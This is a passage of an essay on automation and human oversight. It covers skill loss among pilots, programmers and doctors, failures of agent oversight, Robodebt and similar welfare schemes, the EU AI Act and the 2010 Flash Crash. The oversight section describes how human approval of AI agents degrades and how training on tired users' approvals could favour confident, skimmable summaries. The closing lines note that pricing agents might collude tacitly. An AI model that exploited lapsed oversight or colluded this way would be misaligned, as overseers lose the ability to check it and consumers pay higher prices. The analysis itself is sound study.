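Two experiments help to distinguish losing an old skill from failing to learn a new one. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. Most of the pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step or recognising that an instrument had failed.

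This supports only part of Bainbridge's argument, because she expected manual skills to suffer too. But in their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his co-authors cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation has reduced pilots' manual skills. Casner and colleagues did not test their pilots before years of automated flying, so they could not tell how much skill each had lost. Their results still suggest that a supervisor may be able to operate the controls but fail to understand what is going wrong.

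Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who were still learning a skill. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, against 67% for the others. Those with the assistant finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill programmers need to check an assistant's work.

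Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score better than those who let it write everything. But the programmers chose how to use it, so the more curious or able ones may have asked more questions. The experiment also consisted of a single session followed immediately by a quiz, so it did not measure how much anyone would know after a year on the job.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of causation than the Polish comparison, though it concerns a different harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a similar pattern across learning experiments, in which AI can improve immediate performance while later unaided ability stays flat or falls, depending on how people use it. The paper warns that a failure to train the next generation could go unnoticed, because current data on AI use mostly record people applying skills they already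 have. It does not claim that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

### How supervising AI agents may weaken the supervisor

Bainbridge's operators spent most of their time waiting for something to happen, whereas AI agents keep asking their users to approve things. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that Bainbridge's conclusion applies to these users as well, and summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". A programmer using an agent is supposed to judge every step it proposes while trying to finish her own work. The agent produces plans and code faster than she can read them, and after many harmless requests she starts to approve without looking. She also writes less code herself, which over time makes her worse at recognising bad code.

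AI systems add a danger that Bainbridge did not have to consider. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate these systems, and a tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If the developer treats this approval as a sign of success, training will favour such summaries, even if no developer intends this, and they will make careful checking even less likely.

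Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility but do not measure it. Their position paper relies on other people's studies, many of them about chatbots or older kinds of automation, and on programmers' own accounts of boredom. These sources are stronger evidence that people check too little than that they permanently lose the ability to check.

Some of the proposed remedies are for developers. An agent could ask for approval only when an action has serious consequences, and could group related changes for a person to review together. It could also ask the user to record her own view before showing its recommendation, so that she does not anchor on the machine's answer.

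Employers would have to change how they organise work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. The person who approves an output should not benefit from its approval. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, or check whether review times are falling while approval rates stay the same. In the earlier example of the clerk with 400 decisions a day, either method could reveal, before a serious error got through, that she had stopped checking.

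Monitoring of this kind is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and employers could use it to rate their staff. It is also easy to game, since a clerk who knows her employer is timing her can leave each file open longer without reading it. Early evidence suggests users dislike designs that reduce overreliance, so companies may hesitate to adopt them. Mitchell and colleagues did not test their remedies together and call for others to evaluate them.

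Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The researchers reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They answer that reading an explanation requires the same attention that has already lapsed, and that a wrong explanation may only make the user more confident. Some also expect well-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary. The researchers reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that safety rules require oversight now.

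The Norwegian results somewhat support the first objection, since those doctors showed no clear lasting loss of skill after working with the software. But the comparison does not settle much, because a doctor who searches the bowel herself every day gets far more practice than a programmer who only approves an agent's code.

### When losing a skill matters

Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine to calculators and autopilots, and call the change in doctors' skills "skill reallocation". Many people can no longer do long division, and few of them are worse off for it. Similarly, if software reliably spots growths, a doctor can spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing every fold of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. On this view, the joint performance of doctor and software is what matters, so a decline in her unaided work is harmless as long as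 their joint results improve.

The software may not improve detection even while doctors are using it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which it raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. In their own four centres, however, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than the 28.4% before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have exaggerated the benefit because doctors in the comparison group had already become worse at working without the software. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a 2026 randomised trial in centres that already performed well, found the software no worse than standard examination but not clearly better, and most of the additional adenomas were tiny.

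Whether patients get cancer matters more to them than detection rates. A conference study reported by the medical news site HMP Global Learning Network found bowel cancer within 6 to 36 months of a colonoscopy in 0.11% of patients in the AI era, against 0.21% before. The difference is about one cancer per thousand patients, and other improvements between the two periods might explain it. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancer cases or deaths.

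Even a clear gain while the software is running would not help when it is off. Suppose doctors who have come to rely on it find adenomas in 22.4% of patients without it and, with the 8.1-point gain from the trials, in 30.5% with it. Their average would beat the old 28.4% only if the software were running in about three-quarters of examinations or more. In the Polish centres the software added just 2.9 points, so even using it in every examination would not make up for the loss. If hospitals share a supplier, one fault could leave many of them without the software at the same time.

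Even when the software is working, it can miss unfamiliar cases. In a letter published alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warned that doctors may start looking for the software's marks instead of for polyps. They added that the software has had little effect on the detection of serrated polyps, some of which can also lead to cancer. Pedersen and colleagues mention that inflammatory bowel disease can change the lining of the bowel in ways that may be missing from the software's training images. In such cases the software marks nothing, and the patient depends on the doctor's own search.

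Someone must also be able to check the software. If an update makes it overlook a certain kind of growth, a doctor who has learned to trust it may miss that growth too, and the clinic's records will show only a drop in findings. Van de Sande and colleagues accept that skill reallocation becomes unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if automation is absent or wrong. They recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI and schedule regular practice with it switched off. If the software helps, patients examined during that practice lose its benefit, unless the doctors practise on simulators.

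## Automated debt collection by the state: Australia's Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government used a computer program to look for welfare recipients who had declared too little income, and demanded money back from those it identified. According to the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The program applied a fixed rule that did not match the law, and it did not learn or adapt.

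### How averaging created debts

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients declared their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits agency. The tax office had a different figure, the total each employer reported paying a person over a period of up to a year. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, compared the two.

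The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps. The program took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. It then compared this average with the income the person had declared for each fortnight. Where the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference. If they could not, it reclaimed the part of their benefit that they would have lost at the higher income.

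Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and then loses her job. From January to June she earns nothing, truthfully reports this, and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight.

| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit per fortnight | A$0 | A$500 |
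| Earnings according to the program | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

Under a simplified version of the benefit rules, her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would cut it by A$450, so the program calculates an overpayment of A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. With the 10% penalty that it added to many debts, the department demands A$6,435 from her, although she owes nothing.

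The program averaged income over whatever period the employer had stated, which was not always a full year, according to the overview by the royal commission into the scheme, reproduced at length in the legal blog barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). If the woman's employer had reported July to December, the program would have calculated A$2,000 for each of those fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to give a period more precise than the tax year. Even correct dates would not have helped a casual worker whose hours changed from week to week. Professor Whiteford of the Australian National University found that almost no recipients with earnings earned a completely stable amount, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

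Replying to the department could also create a debt. Its letter asked people to confirm the employer's name and the amount earned. The woman in the example would have recognised A$26,000 as her pay for the year and confirmed it, and the program would then have averaged it. The department did not warn people that it would average the amount they confirmed.

### From an officer's check to the recipient's proof

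Centrelink had compared its records with tax data for years, but a mismatch used to only start an inquiry. Officers selected about 20,000 files a year in which an overpayment looked most likely. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch was still unexplained, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. They averaged income only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement.

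Under Robodebt, the tax figure was enough to establish a debt unless the recipient disproved it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that people had to find payslips and bank statements that the department had the power to obtain itself. The demands went back as far as five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had since gone out of business.

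From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notifications a week, as many as the files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during this phase. Officials had intended this, because the projected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. They left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

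If nobody replied, the program averaged the income and the department claimed the debt. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, and many letters went to addresses that former recipients had left years before. One of these former recipients was Deanna Amato, who later brought a test case. According to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, the department claimed A$2,754 and seized her tax refund before she knew she had a debt. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had a debt based on averaging.

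Some of these people had been overpaid. When officials recalculated debts from payslips or other evidence, some recipients owed as much as the department had collected, or more. The figure of 433,000 counts people whose debts had no proper legal basis, including some who did owe money.

### Why the scheme lasted four years

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in late 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law. In February 2015 a briefing for ministers stated that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet the following month did not mention averaging and claimed that no legislation was necessary.

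Several bodies could have stopped the scheme after it began. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, examined it in 2017. Officials gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging. When he asked about the earlier advice, they gave him a false explanation of why it no longer applied. He concluded that the program raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers used his report to answer critics.

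Members of an appeals tribunal also set aside individual debts because averaging could not prove them. The department recalculated those debts but kept averaging for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

Two court cases finally forced the government to address whether averaging was lawful. In the first, the department recalculated the woman's debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior legal officer, who advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence of steady earnings. In November the government conceded the second case, Amato's. According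 to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the resulting court order stated that the decision-maker could not have been satisfied that Amato owed the amount claimed. The government also accepted that the penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful.

### Settlements and consequences for officials

In 2020 the government promised to refund the money it had collected through averaging and cancel the remaining debts. A class action brought a further A$112 million, which the Federal Court approved in June 2021. Justice Murphy called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration", but he saw little evidence that officials had known it was unlawful and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

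The royal commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, later obtained thousands of documents that changed this picture. In July 2023 it concluded that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a finding that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that Holmes also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation.

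The new evidence allowed claimants to challenge the 2021 settlement. They alleged misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew, or were recklessly indifferent to whether, they were acting unlawfully, and that they knew of or disregarded the likely harm. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Attorney-General Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, said it could be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029*, approved the settlement in June 2026. Because the parties settled, no court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance.

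Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people registered for compensation. Most people who had repaid money under the scheme can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss, while people who repaid nothing can receive A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone eligible may instead ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt had materially contributed to the death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, individually assessed payments are expected to start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

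Officials have faced few formal penalties. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former public servants had breached the service's code of conduct. The royal commission had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. It reversed that decision after its inspector criticised its head for not withdrawing from the matter despite a conflict of interest (Mondaq, *The NACC confirms investigation of 6 referrals from the Robodebt Scheme*).

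In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, who included Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions to its investigators were not admissible in a criminal trial. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticised the commission for hearing the evidence in private.

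### Similar failures in Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a program called MiDAS in October 2013 to detect fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a US federal appeals court summarised claimants' allegations, which describe a system closely resembling Robodebt. The claimants said that the program spread people's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter and treated failure to answer its questionnaire as grounds for a finding of fraud. Penalties could reach four times the amount in dispute.

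Michigan later reviewed its fraud findings, and Robert Charette (2018) reported the results in *IEEE Spectrum*. The program had decided 40,195 cases alone, and 85% of those findings were wrong, compared with 44% in the 22,589 cases where a person had played some part. Michigan stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015. In 2022 its Supreme Court allowed victims to sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to a US$20 million settlement.

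In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead to a demand for a full year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications its staff should check. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) described the model as self-learning and reported that it used lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials received no explanation of why the model had given a high score to the applications they reviewed.

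The Dutch state has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims. This number is not the model's error rate, because many of the parents suffered from harsh repayment rules or from fraud investigations that did not depend on the model. The political effect was much greater than in Michigan. After a parliamentary inquiry found "unprecedented injustice", Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021. His party won the election two months later, and he remained prime minister.

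### Was automation the cause?

One could object that Robodebt was crude arithmetic, and that officials caused the harm by choosing and defending an unlawful rule. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, blamed a human failure to judge what the machine could do. The scheme's history supports her view. In 2015, before the online system existed, department staff ran a version by hand, and they too relied on the tax data to claim a debt when a person did not respond.

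The objection is right about autonomy, because Robodebt's program never took an action that its makers had not foreseen. The scheme is therefore no evidence that unpredictable machines harm welfare recipients. The Dutch model comes closer to being such evidence, since it could adjust how it scored people, but officials and legislators had set the repayment rules that ruined families.

Automation still made the harm much larger. Checking 20,000 cases a week the old way would have taken about 50 times as much work as before, and the cost would have used up much of the expected savings. The department would have had to review far fewer people or abandon the plan.

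Automation also changed who made the decision. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* (Salvini, Reinmund and colleagues) examines such shifts in aviation, road vehicles and social care. Under the old process, an officer with the woman's file could have found out that she had stopped working in December. Under Robodebt, the people who wrote the rule had in effect decided her case before anyone saw it, and the staff she could reach had little power to change the result. In an account from a 2022 Senate report, extracted in barnoldlaw (2022), staff told a caller that nobody could override the computer and that they could only reduce the repayments. This fits Surber's use of "autonomy" for outcomes that nobody answers for, although investigators later identified the people responsible.

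More autonomous software would make that identification harder. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish a user's choice of goal from an AI agent's choice of how to reach it. They argue that regulation assumes people can foresee and control the risks of what they do, and that agents make both harder. Robodebt ran for four years even though officials could state its rule in one sentence and had received a legal warning before the launch. If an agency told an AI agent to recover overpayments and let it choose the method, the agency's lawyers might not know which rule to examine.

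### Would a human reviewer have helped?

The usual remedy is to have a person check the machine's decisions. The Australian Human Rights Commission, for example, recommended human oversight, review and intervention for government decisions supported by AI. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that an official be free to depart from its advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

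Green argued that the evidence does not support the assumption behind all these policies. In the studies he reviewed, people often deferred to a program when it was wrong, overrode it when it was right, and could not reliably tell the difference. Giving officials more discretion could introduce new bias. A human reviewer may also make a faulty program seem acceptable, and agencies and suppliers can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

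The welfare cases support much of this criticism. In Michigan, findings with some human involvement were wrong 44% of the time, about half as often as fully automated ones but still a terrible error rate. The people involved may have helped, or they may have received easier cases. Dutch officials had to review applications without knowing why the model had flagged them. Reviewers who mostly approve a machine's output may also lose skill over time, although the colonoscopy studies don't establish how quickly.

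For Robodebt, what a human reviewer had to check would have mattered more than whether there was one. The sum in the example is correct, since A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000, and a reviewer who checked only the calculation would have approved it. The reviewer would also have had to find out when the woman had worked, from her employer if necessary. The department had removed this work to save money. A rule that required only a human signature would have preserved most of the savings, but it would also have left most of the false debts in place.

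Green proposed shifting the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and present evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review and reject the plan. Officials could still mislead the people who approve it, as they misled the Australian cabinet, but it would have been harder to leave income averaging out of a document that welfare groups and outside lawyers could read.

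Several of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) follow a similar approach. The commission asked the government to consider a common legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, departments would explain in plain language how their systems work, publish the rules for experts to examine and give people a clear way to seek review. The commission also wanted a body with power to audit such systems, and it wanted new proposals to go to cabinet with legal advice on whether they required legislation. Carney's earlier criticism of averaging had helped prompt the 2018 draft advice. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he writes that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural reasons why governments build such schemes.

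### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

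- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires an organisation using a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

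Article 14 requires more than an official's signature. An official who could disregard the program's output might have cancelled a false Robodebt, and one who understood its limits might have asked about the dates of employment. The article requires that officials be able to do both, but it does not set a maximum caseload or an error rate that the official and the system together must meet. Green's evidence also suggests that telling officials about automation bias may not protect them from it. Article 27 comes closer to Green's proposal because it requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, although it does not require public approval.

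These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even after December 2027, a European copy of Robodebt might not be subject to Article 14. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. That probably excludes Robodebt's averaging, though the Act would probably cover the Dutch model. European data protection law partly fills this gap by restricting significant decisions based solely on automated processing, whether or not the software counts as AI. An agency might try to avoid that restriction by adding an official who approves whatever the program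 proposes. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, which held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

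## Trading programs that react to one another: the Flash Crash of 2010

Trading programs constantly affect one another, because each reacts to prices and volumes that the others have just produced. Robodebt's program, by contrast, handled each file separately, so a false debt for one person did not change the calculation for the next. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points in minutes, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*.

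The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversee US futures and share trading. The commissions took no position on its conclusions.

### From the first sale to the recovery

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis as insurance, since it gains on the contracts when share prices fall. E-minis trade only on one electronic exchange in Chicago, where a central program matches buyers with sellers.

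Traders were already nervous that day. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) pointed to worsening economic news from Europe and noted that sellers had trouble finding buyers by mid-afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about US$4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the same firm had once taken more than five hours to sell a similar amount.

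The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold a position for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. They bought cheap E-minis and sold the corresponding shares, or a fund that tracks the same index. Their trades kept prices in the two markets close together but also spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market.

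At around 2:41 the high-frequency traders began to sell the contracts they had built up. With few other buyers, they passed contracts rapidly among themselves, which the regulators' staff compared to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds before the fall ended, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes.

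A safeguard at the exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and soon began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling, because the pause applied only to the futures. Small investors had left orders to sell if a price dropped below a set level, and the fall set off these orders when hardly anyone was buying. Some could be filled only at "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as a cent that dealers posted to satisfy a rule and never expected to honour. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to where it had started.

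### How trading volume sped up the sale

It makes sense for a large seller to sell more when others trade more, because its sales disturb the price less in a busy market. But this rule fails when traders raise the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth.

Suppose traders exchange 20,000 contracts in a minute. The program sells 9% of that, or 1,800, in the next minute. If high-frequency traders double the volume to 40,000 by reselling to one another, the program sells 3,600, although nobody new wants to own the contracts.

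The program's own sales also count towards the volume it measures. Suppose everyone else's trading stays at 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *n* times before the minute ends. The program's sales per minute, *s*, then settle where *s* = 0.09 × (20,000 + *n* × *s*), which gives *s* = 1,800 / (1 − 0.09*n*).

| Times each contract changes hands | Program's sales per minute |
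|---|---|
| 1 | about 2,000 |
| 5 | about 3,300 |
| 10 | 18,000 |
| 12 | no stable level, sales keep growing |

In this simple model, sales keep accelerating only if each contract changes hands more than 11 times a minute. The real program sold an average of about 2,600 contracts a minute before the pause, so the feedback probably sped up its selling without making it accelerate indefinitely. In his 2014 slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle argued that the hot-potato trading sped up the sale and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

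The speed of the sale cannot explain the crash by itself. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 after it, by about 2:51. It sold more than twice as fast after the pause as before, yet the price rose because buyers had come back.

The seller, Waddell & Reed, denied having disrupted the market. According to FOW, the firm replied that 5.7 million contracts had changed hands that day. Its order was only 1.3% of that total, but the day's volume is the wrong comparison because the market had buyers for about 1,000 contracts when the firm was selling.

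Analysts also disagree about how aggressively the program sold. The market data company Nanex argued that the program never submitted orders that would trade immediately against waiting bids. A later study by Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were of that kind.

### What the high-frequency traders did and did not cause

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They looked for accounts that traded on the first three days without building up large holdings. They labelled the most active of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers, then examined what the same accounts did during the crash.

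A 2014 revision of the paper concludes that the high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Their positions were too small to have caused it. In the final version, published in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, compared with the 75,000 for sale. Kyle pointed out that, for the same reason, high-frequency traders could not have prevented the crash by buying.

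Fast trading programs contributed to the fall through their speed. Suppose buyers are waiting for 100 contracts at the best price, and a fast program detects that the price is about to drop. It sells to those last buyers before slower traders can, and then trades at the new, lower price. On a calm day this brings the price change forward by a few milliseconds. On 6 May, with prices already falling and few buyers left, the same tactic used up the remaining bids sooner and made the fall steeper.

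The 2017 version compares each group's trading with price changes second by second. High-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose, and on the three days before the crash the price then stayed higher for the next 20 seconds. Market makers tended to buy as the price fell, which steadies a market. The market makers' pattern changed during the crash, but the high-frequency traders' pattern did not.

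The high-frequency traders could still be partly to blame, because a program that always behaves the same way can be nearly harmless on a calm day and do real damage when buyers are scarce. The finding also means that a supervisor watching these firms for unusual behaviour might have found nothing to investigate. Kirilenko and colleagues could not measure how much the tactic cost the market makers, because the CFTC closed academic access to the data after their first results appeared.

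Their explanation of the crash draws on a model by the economists Huang and Wang. Market makers pay to be present all day, so they keep only enough capacity for ordinary days. Even without bad news, a sale larger than they can absorb pushes the price down until it is low enough to attract other buyers. This can happen without computers, but in the Flash Crash trading software linked the markets so tightly that the whole process took minutes and few people could step in.

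### The dispute over spoofing

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the US Department of Justice brought 22 criminal counts against a possible culprit, Navinder Singh Sarao, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Prosecutors accused Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept. Large sell orders lead other traders and their programs to expect a lower price, and the spoofer profits when they react.

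The CFTC alleged that on 6 May Sarao's program kept sell orders worth US$170 million to US$200 million in the E-mini market and changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

His guilt does not prove that he caused the crash. By the CFTC's own account, he switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on other days without any crash. The CFTC claimed only that his orders had contributed to the imbalance between sellers and buyers. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, concluded that spoofing was unlikely to have been the cause and blamed market conditions together with the large sale. The day after the official report came out, Chilton had similarly written that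 "there was no one culprit".

Sarao's role affects whether the crash counts as a peacetime accident, since a spoofer deliberately deceives other traders. But even if his orders made the market more fragile, other people's programs spread the fall from futures to shares without anyone intending it.

### Circuit breakers, and why a market can stop

The safeguard that ended the fall in the E-mini detects chain reactions among stop orders. Many traders place these orders, which become orders to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next stop order. If such a chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, the exchange stops matching orders for five seconds, though traders can still submit, change and cancel them. The exchange then sets a single price by auction, as it does every morning, and normal trading resumes.

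During the pause, a program gains nothing by selling faster than the others, and buyers who have withdrawn have time to return. In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues recommended wider use of such short pauses. They preferred them to taxes or limits on fast trading, whose cost they expected the firms to pass on to other traders. The timing of events on 6 May supports their recommendation, though we cannot tell from a single pause what the price would have done without it.

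Regulators soon extended the idea to shares. In May 2010 the SEC's chairman told Congress that the agency was working with exchanges on a pause for any share whose price moved too far. Since 2013 exchanges have kept trades within a band around each share's recent average price, and they pause trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band. All US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The index was down more than 8% at its lowest on 6 May 2010, so the present rule would have halted the market. The rule did halt trading on four days in March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

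These circuit breakers can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 exchanges paused individual shares and exchange-traded funds almost 1,300 times, and many funds traded far from the value of the shares they held. A fund is hard to price while trading in some of its shares is paused. In January 2016 China dropped a new market-wide breaker within its first week, after investors appeared to rush to sell before it halted trading.

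Even so, a market is unusually easy to stop. The exchange controls the program that matches orders, so it can halt all trading there at once. Investors still own what they owned before the halt, and few of them are harmed by a delay of five seconds or even 15 minutes. The exchange also has a practised procedure for restarting, and it can cancel the worst trades afterwards.

Few other systems have all these advantages. An aircraft cannot pause mid-flight, and a hospital cannot reverse a wrong injection. AI agents that thousands of companies run on their own computers have no central operator who could halt them all.

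### Similar models and higher prices

The programs of 2010 mostly followed strategies that their owners had chosen. AI agents may choose their own way to reach a goal, and many of them may depend on the same few models. Suppose ten funds each use an agent that wrongly decides to sell on one day in 100. If the errors are independent, all ten will make the mistake on the same day once in 100 billion billion days. If the funds use the same model with the same data and instructions, all ten could make it together once in 100 days. The rate for real funds would be between these two.

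Shared errors differ from herding, in which traders copy one another. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave language models a laboratory test of herding that economists had designed for people. The models relied more on their own information than people did and followed the crowd less. This is mildly reassuring about herding, but agents can still make the same mistake without copying one another.

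Agents that set prices could do harm without causing a crash. Companies break competition law if they agree to keep prices high, but their pricing programs may keep prices high without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

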